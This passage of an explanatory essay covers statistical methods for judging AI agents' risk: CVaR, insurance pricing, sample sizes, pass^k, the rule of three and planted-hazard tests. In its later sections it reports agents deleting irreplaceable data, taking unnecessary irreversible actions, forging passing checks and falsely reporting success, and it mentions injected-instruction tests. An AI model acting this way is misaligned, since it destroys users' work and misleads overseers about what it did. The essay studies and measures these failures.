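| Wrong refunds on at most 0.02% of runs | Within limit | Within limit | C, on expected value |
| Wrong refunds on at most 0.005% of runs | Within limit | Over limit | A |

#### Variance

A mean-variance rule subtracts a penalty for variation:

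score = mean − k × variance

The variance of a run is about 4 for A and 2,505 for C, so A has the higher score if k is more than about 0.00005. Investors often use a related method, associated with the economist Harry Markowitz, to find the portfolio with the lowest variance among those that meet a required expected return.

The rule's main weakness is that it penalises unexpected gains as much as unexpected losses. A version of A that also recovered a forgotten $5,000 debt for the shop on one run in 10,000 would never be worse than the original, and its expected value would be 50 cents higher. But with k at 0.0003, its score would be $4.05, so the rule would favour the original.

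This matters less when results follow a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve). *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) proves that, when losses are normally distributed and the requirement on expected return is binding, the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the lowest CVaR. C's total value over millions of independent requests would be close to normally distributed, but the value of a single run is not.

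#### Conditional value at risk

Rockafellar and Uryasev define CVaR as the average loss in the bad end of the distribution, beyond the value at risk (VaR). VaR is the smallest amount that the loss will not exceed with a chosen probability β, usually 90%, 95% or 99%. It does not depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. C succeeds on 99% of runs, so its VaR at all three levels is a gain of $5, and the gain would still be $5 if a wrong refund cost $5 million.

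Rockafellar and Uryasev show that a single minimization gives CVaR without the need to find VaR first:

CVaR = minimum over a of [a + average of max(loss − a, 0) ÷ (1 − β)]

The minimum occurs when a equals VaR. For C at 95%, that is −$5, since a gain counts as a negative loss. A harmless failure exceeds it by $7 and a wrong refund by $5,005, so CVaR is

−5 + (0.99% × 7 + 0.01% × 5,005) ÷ 5% = $6.40

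Their original paper assumes that the probability of a loss changes smoothly with its size. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the method to other distributions, such as C's, which has only three possible values.

The main weakness of CVaR is that someone has to choose the cut-off. C looks better than A over the worst 10% of runs because nine tenths of those runs are successes, which offset the wrong refunds. Over the worst 5%, there are too few successes to do this, so C no longer looks better. Liu and colleagues argue that no single cut-off is likely to suit every use of a language model. They suggest focusing on rarer failures for medical advice than for creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less useful.

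The deployer also has to choose the period over which to measure earnings. If the shop looks at ten-day totals instead of single runs and failures are independent, C earns an average of about $32,000 in its worst 5% of periods, compared with about $42,600 for A. A is then better at all three usual cut-offs, although C doesn't lose money on average even in those periods.

Finally, choosing by CVaR alone ignores most of the gains. A deployer can instead choose the agent with the highest expected value among those whose CVaR is below a limit. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) applies this approach to investment returns.

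#### Fixed probability limits

The main weakness of fixed limits, like those in RADE, is that no gain can justify exceeding them. If C earned $50 per success instead of $5, a run would be worth about $49, but a limit of 0.005% would still exclude C in favour of A. This may be right for deaths or for harm to people who never agreed to the risk, but it makes little sense for a $5,000 refund that the shop can afford.

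### Risk in chains of agents

When a task passes through several agents, the deployer has to combine the risks of all the steps. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) represents the possible chains as paths through a graph, where each link is an agent, and defines a chain's loss as the largest loss at any step. This suits privacy breaches, since a customer's data is exposed even if only one agent leaks it, but it understates financial losses, because three $5,000 mistakes cost $15,000.

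Shabadi and Alur look for the chain with the lowest VaR. The number of chains can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so their algorithm avoids testing each one and instead divides a total risk budget among the steps. If α₁ is the probability that the first agent's loss exceeds some amount, α₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then

P(any agent's loss exceeds the amount) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ

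A shop that accepts a 0.03% chance of a data leak per request could allow each of its three agents a 0.01% chance, or allow more for the agent whose leaks are hardest to prevent and less for the others. This works because the chance that at least one agent leaks data is no more than the sum of their individual chances, a rule known as the union bound. The rule holds even if the agents tend to fail together, but the sum then overstates the risk. If their failures are independent, the sum is nearly exact. With a total allowed risk of 10% and enough samples, it is then off by at most half a percentage point.

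In tests on simulated navigation, manipulation and box-carrying tasks, the algorithm picked the same chain as an exhaustive search. When it divided a 10% budget among eight agents in one chain, it gave 2.3 points to one agent and none to another. In a separate simulation, the estimates remained reasonable when the correlation between losses was as high as 0.5, but broke down when it was perfect. The tested agents were control programs trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that losses are harder to define for language-model agents, and that using AI judges or people to score them can be expensive and noisy.

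*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a shared budget to language-model agents and updates it during the run, so a risky early step leaves less of it for later steps.

### Insuring agent losses

A firm that cannot absorb a large loss may be able to insure against it. Xu and colleagues propose setting a premium for each run, based on the customer, the task and the agent's actions:

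premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR of the worst 5%

The factor θ adds a margin to the expected loss, and λ adds a charge for the capital the insurer needs to cover very large claims.

In a worked example by Xu and colleagues, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a live database. The conversion raises the estimated probability of failure from about 6% to 23%, and a final check of the database lowers it to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which adds three amounts to the expected loss: 5% of that loss (θ = 5%), 0.3 times the conditional value at risk (λ = 0.3, CVaR of about $18,327), and $50 for administration.

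That CVaR appears too low. If there is a 22% chance of a loss that averages $29,200, the worst 5% of outcomes are all losses, so CVaR must be at least $29,200 and the premium at least about $15,600. Either premium is far more than the $80 that Xu and colleagues assume for an engineer's review. Their rule for stopping risky actions would have triggered an alert at the conversion step.

CVaR is never lower than the expected loss, so with the same θ and λ the formula gives a premium of at least 135% of the expected loss. C's wrong refunds cost 50 cents per run on average, so insuring against them would cost at least 67.5 cents and leave C worth at most about $4.26. A firm that would have to insure C on these terms should choose A.

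#### The 72% reduction in CVaR

Insurance transfers a loss but does not prevent it, so Xu and colleagues also tested controls that send a run for review when the expected saving exceeds the cost. On 1,000 recorded coding-agent runs from the SWE-smith collection, these controls cut CVaR by 72%, to about $3,070, while intervening in 18.8% of runs. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool, affected 25.7% of runs and left CVaR at about $5,020.

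Xu and colleagues simulated the losses from the agents' real actions. They assigned each run to an imagined customer, such as a software company with $35,000 of assets exposed or a financial team with $250,000. They then calculated losses using rules based partly on public incidents, and assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent. The 72% is therefore a simulated reduction in losses that depends on these assumptions.

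An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the dollar amounts. Their risk score also only weakly predicts whether a coding task will fail. A failed run has a higher score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

#### The cost of covering large claims

Their simulations also suggest that insurance for agents could be expensive. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of simulated periods, assuming the insurer had no other capital. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%. But in a related simulation without controls, the same increase reduced the share of runs worth insuring from 78.7% to 51.5%. With λ still at 1, reviews and other controls raised that share to 67.5%, because they reduced the large losses that the insurer had to charge for.

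## How many runs an estimate needs

So far, the example has assumed the shop knows exactly how often each agent succeeds and issues wrong refunds, but a real shop has to estimate those rates from test runs. The tasks in its test are a sample of those that could arrive, and each run shows one way the agent could handle a task. The number of runs the shop needs depends on how much results vary between tasks and between runs of the same task, and on how much of the agent's value depends on rare events.

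### Variation between tasks and within them

Suppose an agent passes task i with probability pᵢ. The variance of these probabilities across tasks, σ_b², measures the variation between tasks. Results also vary within a task unless pᵢ is 0 or 1. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ), and σ_w² is the average of this over all tasks. If testers draw n tasks at random and run the agent k times on each, the standard error of the pass rate, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

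standard error = √(σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (n × k))

More tasks reduce both terms, but more repeats reduce only the one for variation within tasks.

For pass-or-fail results, the two variances always add up to p × (1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the share that comes from differences between tasks, known as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

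ICC = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_w²)

An agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest has an ICC of 1. An agent with the same chance on every task has an ICC of 0. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, two agents both have a pass rate of 73%, but one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30. The formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Test | Total runs | ICC 0.66 | ICC 0.30 |
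|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 tasks, 40 runs each | 400 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 400 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 400 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | no limit | 3.6 | 2.4 |

If testers can make 400 runs, it is best to run 400 different tasks once each, whichever agent they are testing. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using every available task before adding repeats.

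That advice assumes that a new task costs no more than another run. In practice somebody has to write the task and a program to mark it. If writing a task costs t times as much as a run, the best number of repeats is about

k = √(t × σ_w² ÷ σ_b²)

If a task costs $100 to write and a run costs $1, that means about seven runs per task for the agent with an ICC of 0.66 and 15 for the other.

A common mistake is to count repeated runs as if they were new tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that does this by dividing the variance by the total number of runs. They ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. For those 3,200 runs, the formula would give a 95% margin of about 1.5 points either side of the 77.3% average. They report a margin of about 8.5 points, close to what the two-part formula gives.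 The margin is that wide because the runs cover only 50 questions.

### Repeating the same 500 tasks

If the question is only how well an agent does on one fixed set of tasks, variation between tasks adds no uncertainty to the estimate, but variation between runs of the same task still does. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests for each fix. They tested every combination of three models, two sets of agent software and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every issue ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

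A round is one run on every task. The gap between an agent's best and worst rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Typical rounds were closer to the average, with a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Most papers report a single round, so an improvement of two or three points may be luck.

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next token (a word or part of one). At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly, but the scores varied about as much as before. One agent's ten rounds at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small rounding differences, which can depend on how a server groups requests, can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the run.

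Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero on the same issue in Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the problem. Temperature zero can also lower an agent's success rate. With one set of agent software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

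To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about this many rounds of each:

rounds per agent = 16 × (standard deviation of a round)² ÷ (difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between agents takes nine rounds, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 rounds means 18,000 runs of each agent.

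These numbers apply only to the same 500 issues. With one set of software, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that about half of the variance in its results came from differences between runs of the same task. Ten rounds would reduce the standard error of its average on those issues from 1.5 points to 0.5. If the average is used to estimate performance on similar issues in general, ten rounds would reduce the standard error only from 2.1 points to 1.6, and no number of rounds would reduce it below 1.5.

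All three models are weaker than the best current ones, whose scores should vary less. If an agent passes 95% of 500 tasks, the standard deviation of its score between rounds can't be more than about 1 point, because it fails so few tasks.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Repeats are the only way to measure consistency, which testers usually report with three numbers:

- pass@1, the average of pᵢ over all tasks, is the chance that one attempt succeeds.
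- pass@k, the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k, the average of pᵢ^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Suppose a steady agent passes the same 60% of tasks on every attempt and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of passing any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 60%. Over five attempts, the steady agent has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 60%, while the erratic agent has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%.

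Testers don't know pᵢ, so they estimate these numbers by running each task m times and counting the successes, c. Raising c ÷ m to the power k gives a biased estimate, so testers usually calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If eight of ten runs succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%, compared with 64% from squaring 80%.

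Real agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one, as GPT-4o did on τ-bench. The DeepSWE-preview agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. An agent based on Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that a single success rate hides how consistent an agent is.

If each request gets one attempt and every failure is equally bad, the steady and erratic agents have the same expected value. The difference between them matters when the same task recurs, such as a nightly report that has to be right every time, or when a deployer can retry. Retrying favours the erratic agent only if failures are harmless and someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Letting agent B make five attempts at each refund would raise the chance of at least one wrong $5,000 refund from 0.2% to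 about 1%.

#### Three attempts at office work

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long office tasks, most of which involve several business applications. Four of the models had three attempts at each task, and their best attempts scored about 8 points higher on average than a single attempt, with partial credit for completed steps. Agents rarely finished a whole task. On a single attempt, the best model finished four of the 106 tasks (3.8%) and the next-best models finished two, a difference far too small to rank them.

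Shi and colleagues explain the low completion rate with the same arithmetic as pass^k, applied to the steps within a task. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 12 steps right would complete all 12 only 54% of the time.

Their examples also show why the best attempt can be hard to identify. In an expenses task, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a bill's date as 19 March instead of 20 March. It noted the mistake and planned to correct it, but the correction never took effect. Its final report nonetheless gave the date as 20 March, so a deployer who chose between attempts by reading the agent's reports would have counted this one as a success.

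#### What the ICC adds

For two attempts, the ICC gives pass^2 directly:

pass^2 = p² + ICC × p × (1 − p)

The two agents both pass 73% of runs. The one with an ICC of 0.66 passes two attempts at the same task 66% of the time, while the one with an ICC of 0.30 does so 59% of the time. The ICC is therefore useful for comparing agents with similar pass rates.

Mustahsan and colleagues go too far in arguing that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. In their own results on FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search was right 77.3% of the time with an ICC of 0.50, while the older GPT-4o with web search was right 63.5% of the time with an ICC of 0.74. By their rule, a deployer should distrust the improvement. But GPT-5 would get a question right twice in a row about 69% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has the higher ICC partly because it fails many questions consistently,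 which doesn't help users.

Estimating the ICC takes many runs per question. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.43 from two runs per question but 0.30 from 64. With few runs, luck makes some questions look easier than others, which inflates the estimated variation between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues found that 8 to 16 runs per question were enough on the easier levels, and about 32 on the hardest.

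### Comparing two agents

Testers can make a comparison much more precise by giving both agents the same tasks, since hard tasks then lower both scores. Suppose one agent passes 60% of 500 tasks and another passes 55%. If they attempted different tasks, the standard error of the 5-point gap would be about 3.1 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Now suppose they attempted the same tasks and their results differed on only 75, with the first agent alone passing 50 and the second alone passing 25. The standard error would then be about 1.7 points, and the gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

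Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asks how many of a benchmark's tasks testers need to run to reach the same verdict as the full benchmark. Huang took published results for pairs of agents and revealed them a few tasks at a time. Huang considered a partial test good enough if it rarely picked the wrong agent, included each type of task in about the right proportion, and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided.

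| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to find the higher scorer |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using everyday apps) | 585 | 15% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | about 500 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | 300 | more than 95% |

Smaller tests were more often inconclusive than wrong. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, the method made few errors but left 94% of comparisons undecided. A test can be much shorter if it only has to detect a bigger lead. On SWE-bench Lite, 55% of the tasks were enough to decide whether one agent led by more than 5 points, and 35% were enough for 10 points, but on SWE-bench Verified the share needed stayed at 90%. Running the cheapest tasks first on τ-bench covered a quarter of the tasks for 11.5% of the cost, but it always left some types of task underrepresented and sometimes picked the wrong agent.

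Huang treats the full set of results as the truth and acknowledges that the shares don't apply to future tasks. But the full results also depend partly on luck. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points per round, the gap between two agents has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so another round could easily reverse a 1-point lead. Even if testers need 90% of the tasks to reproduce such a lead, it may be noise.

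#### Hundreds of runs on one task

A company that wants an agent for one particular job can add runs only by repeating that job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 584 times on the single task of improving a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715.

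The main experiment included six pairings of agent software and model, each run 52 times. Their average scores differed by at most 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 among runs of a single pairing. If two pairings with the same model were compared using three runs each, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By the same sample-size formula as before, detecting the largest gap between agents on one model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model.

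A few repeats were much more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. Making three attempts and keeping the best raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first had to discard ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, because they broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation.

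When tested on flights from the following year, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement. More repeats on the original data would not have revealed this, because repeats reduce chance error but can't correct for a test that differs from the real work.

If two agents must each be run more than 100 times to tell which is better, choosing the worse one often does little harm, unless one of them makes rare but serious mistakes.

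### When a few runs decide the average

The standard error of an average value is the standard deviation of a single run's value divided by the square root of the number of independent runs. The shop needs about 17 runs to estimate agent A's expected value to within $1 with 95% confidence. It needs about 190,000 runs for agent B, because B's wrong refunds raise the standard deviation to $224.

Rare gains cause the same difficulty as rare losses. In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight models trade options in a simulation using 2025 market data. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a set date, so it can multiply in value or become worthless within hours. In one test, the models traded options on a US share index fund over 102 days, starting each day with a fresh $10,000 and using options that expired that day. In another, they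 traded around companies' earnings announcements, with 90 to 96 cases per model.

All eight models had a negative median return in both tests. One had a positive mean in the earnings test, and three had slightly positive means in same-day trading:

| Same-day trading | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean daily return | +0.14% | +0.14% | +0.11% |
| 95% interval for the mean | −1.20% to 1.58% | −0.36% to 0.72% | −0.81% to 1.17% |
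| Median daily return | −3.20% | −0.26% | −1.68% |
| Days with a profit | 32% | 39% | 33% |
| Sum of daily returns | +14.39% | +14.35% | +10.96% |
| Best day | +23.05% | +16.82% | +28.81% |
| Sum without the best day | −8.66% | −2.47% | −17.85% |

Each of the three models would have lost money without its best day. All three best days were in April 2025, and without the eight trading days tested that month, all three models would have lost money over the year. The same few weeks in the market produced much of their gains, so the gains are not three independent pieces of evidence.

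Across both tests, Luo and colleagues counted 38 exceptionally large gains and five exceptionally large losses. The models mostly bought options rather than selling them, and a buyer usually loses a little on a trade and occasionally makes a lot.

#### Is the mean the wrong summary?

If a trader starts each day with $10,000, the year's total profit is the mean daily profit times the number of trading days. The mean is therefore useful for estimating total profit, although Luo and colleagues conclude that "mean return is the wrong summary statistic here" because a handful of sessions determine it. GPT-OSS-120B made a total profit of $1,439, whereas multiplying its median return by 102 days would have predicted a loss of about $32,600.

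The share of profitable days is no better as a guide. Gemini-3-Flash made a profit on 47% of days, the most of any model, but lost $1,130 over the year.

The mean is the right quantity for this trader, whose gains and losses don't compound, but 102 days are far too few to estimate it. The widths of the intervals suggest that if MiniMax-M3's true mean were 0.14%, it would need about 3,100 days of trading to have an 80% chance of showing that the mean was above zero. GPT-OSS-120B, whose results varied more, would need about 20,000 days.

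Luo and colleagues are right that the positive means are no reason to use these agents. The intervals are wide, and the simulation assumed almost no cost from the gap between buying and selling prices. With a realistic cost, none of the three means stayed positive, and the average daily return across the eight models fell from −0.22% to −0.45%. They are also right to recommend reporting the whole distribution, which shows how few days the mean depends on. Reporting the median instead, or leaving out the extreme results, would hide the days that decided whether the trader made money.

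### Losses that never appeared in the test

In LiveOption the rare results were mostly gains, so the median made the agents look worse than the mean did. Agent B's rare results are losses, so its median of $5 per run makes it look better than its mean does. A test of B may also contain no wrong refunds, in which case the mean is badly wrong too.

B issues a wrong refund on 0.2% of requests, so the chance that 500 test runs contain none is 0.998^500, or about 37%. The average of the remaining outcomes is

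(95% × $5 − 4.8% × $2) ÷ 99.8% = $4.66

If the sample contained no wrong refunds, B would look better than A, which earns $4.30 a run, although B loses $5.35 a run on average. B's usual 95% interval would be narrow, about $4.53 to $4.80, because the sampled runs hardly varied. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the collected results, would not help either, because it could not draw a wrong refund.

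#### The rule of three

A clean test still limits how common severe failures can be. If an agent fails severely with probability r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

For small r, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−r × n). Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, r × n must be about 3, and

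highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 runs with no wrong refunds, the rate of wrong refunds could still be as high as 0.6%. At $5,000 for each wrong refund, that rate would mean an average loss of $30 a run, so B could be worth anything from a gain of $4.66 a run to a loss of about $25 a run.

This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6%, because that probability depends on what the shop believed before the test. If it had considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, it should now expect a severe failure on about one run in 502, at an average cost of about $10 a run. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for most agents, but a more optimistic shop still has no reason to assume that the rate is zero.

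The shop can also use the rule to plan a test. To keep the average loss from severe failures below a chosen limit, it needs

clean runs = 3 × cost of a severe failure ÷ highest acceptable average loss per run

| What the shop wants to show about B | Highest acceptable loss from wrong refunds, per run | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is better than the employee alone | $4.66 | about 3,200 |
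| Wrong refunds cost at most $1 a run | $1.00 | 15,000 |
| It is better than agent A | $0.36 | about 41,000 |

If a severe failure cost $50,000 instead, limiting the average loss to $1 would take 150,000 clean runs.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. Agent C issues wrong refunds on only 0.01% of requests, an average loss of 50 cents a run, but it has just a 22% chance of completing 15,000 runs without a wrong refund. A single wrong refund doesn't prove that the average loss is above $1, but it raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7, so the shop would need about 23,700 runs in total, with no further failures.

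#### When 500 runs count for fewer

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and that the test tasks resemble the requests the agent will receive. Repeating tasks can break the first assumption. Suppose B issues a wrong refund every time it gets one rare kind of request, and never otherwise. Running it five times on each of 100 requests gives 500 runs but only 100 chances to include that kind. If every run is clean, the highest plausible rate of wrong refunds is 3%, or $150 a run, rather than the 0.6% that 500 independent runs would give. Similarly, one clean run on each of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench would leave a plausible rate of up to 2.6%, and more clean runs on the same tasks might not lower it much.

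The frequency of faulty updates is even harder to estimate. If all of C's wrong refunds came from bad updates, 15,000 clean runs of one version would show that this version is sound, but they would count as only one observation of how often updates go wrong.

For most deployers, 15,000 realistic test runs are expensive and 150,000 are infeasible. They can use fewer runs if they search for severe failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance.

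## Tests that reveal severe failures

Testers can learn more about severe failures without many more runs by looking more closely at the runs they already have, or by setting up runs in which a severe failure is more likely. Runs set up this way inflate the failure rate, so a deployer has to correct the results before using them to calculate an expected value.

### Grading the whole run

Checking the final state reveals only the harms that the test's designer thought to look for. To find more, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to search the records of agents' runs for particular kinds of behavior. The search found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

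An agent can do serious harm in a run that passes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and scientific tasks. In one run that counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

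Most of the 65 unsafe actions found were destructive operations on files, data or databases. None of the 65 was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. A simple text search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the actions, probably because there are many ways to destroy data.

Reading only the end of a run would not help much in detecting failures, because the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs. Some agents also faked their results, for example by writing a placeholder solution or forging a passing check.

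If each unsafe action came from a different run, about 2.6% of runs contained one. This figure is uncertain because the two AI judges that assessed the actions disagreed more about safety than about anything else. It also applies only to these tasks. An agent without access to valuable files could not have done the same damage.

### Planting hazards in the environment

Reading the whole run shows only what went wrong in the test, and test environments often contain little that could go wrong. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) therefore adds hazards to 618 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Each task has a clean version, a version for each hazard that fits it, and a version with all of those hazards. The instruction and the correct result stay the same, so any extra failures come from the hazards. For each hazard,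 the table shows the share of its clean-task passes that a model lost when the hazard was added, averaged over 16 models.

| Hazard | What the agent encounters | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from someone else | Another person asks for a change to what the user requested | 42.2% |
| Unclear error | A change fails without showing whether it took effect | 21.8% |
| Request outside the task | A text asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve | 19.3% |
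| Injected instruction | Text planted in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated | 9.7% |

With all the hazards present, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and the ranking of models changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.4% on the clean tasks to 27.5%, while GPT-6 astra fell from 90.8% to 72.5%.

Lia and Roy Dipta grade each run twice. The original checker decides whether it passed, and a second program looks for seven kinds of failure in the final databases, the record of tool calls and the agent's messages. When agents faced an unclear error, 56.6% of runs passed, but the agent mishandled the error in at most 49.7%, for example by trying again without checking whether the first attempt had worked. If the mishandling rate is at that limit, the two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 6% of runs passed despite the mistake. In about 41% of the mishandled cases,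 the change took effect twice.

The second program also found more harm when all the hazards were present. The share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task rose from 1.5% to 20.0%. The share in which the agent falsely reported success, or claimed to have done something it hadn't, rose from 27.4% to 61.4%.

None of these percentages is a rate of failure in ordinary use, because the testers chose how often the hazards appeared. To get such a rate, a deployer needs to know how often each hazard arises:

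failures per run = frequency of the hazard × chance of failure when it occurs

Suppose a shop's payment system gives an unclear error on one refund in 1,000, and the shop's agent responds to 20% of these errors by sending the money twice. It would therefore duplicate 0.02% of refunds. If each duplicate costs $5,000, the average loss is $1 per refund. The shop can get the error rate from its own records and use the test to measure how often the agent sends a duplicate after an error. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for errors to occur naturally.

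The chance of failure also depends on the details of the hazard. Agents passed 3.6% fewer tests when malicious instructions were injected into emails, but 24.3% fewer when the instructions were injected into text messages. A shop testing an agent would therefore have to copy its own payment system's error messages as closely as possible.

### The Princeton reliability study

Lia and Roy Dipta measured how much hazards reduced an agent's performance. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, instead tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser's team left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

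Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The testers then rewrote each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, changed the names and formats in the agents' tools, and made tool calls fail with 20% probability. After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was. They used an AI judge to look for broken rules.

#### How they score reliability

If p is the share of successful runs on a task, then

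outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. With so few runs, the formula somewhat overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0 but would average 0.2.

The overall consistency score is the average of this number and two others, which measure whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money. Robustness is the pass rate under changed conditions divided by the normal pass rate, with a maximum of 1, averaged over the three kinds of change. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

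overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − share of runs that break a rule × average severity of those runs

The severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. If an agent breaks several rules in a run, only the most severe violation counts.

#### What they found

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to approach a task.

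Some models did noticeably worse when the testers reworded the instructions, but most coped well with failed tool calls and changed formats. This seems to conflict with Lia and Roy Dipta's results, in which agents lost 21.8% of their passes to unclear errors. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can deal with many tool failures by retrying, but retrying after an unclear error can make a payment twice. The strongest models also handled unclear errors well. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, passed 96.6% of the clean tasks and 96.2% of those with an unclear error.

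Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better than earlier models' did. But on GAIA, recent models were not noticeably better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they solved than to those they failed. A shop that has an employee take over when its agent is unsure needs an agent that can distinguish requests it will handle correctly from those it will get wrong. The shop also needs to know the agent's confidence before any money moves, but this study recorded it only at the end.

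Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations were rare, but 26 tasks are too few to estimate how often they occur. By the rule of three, an agent that broke no rules in 26 tasks could still break them in about 11% of similar tasks.

#### Why safety is separate

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging it with the other measures could hide rare, severe harm. An agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time might still get a good overall score. They recommend treating safety as a requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset.

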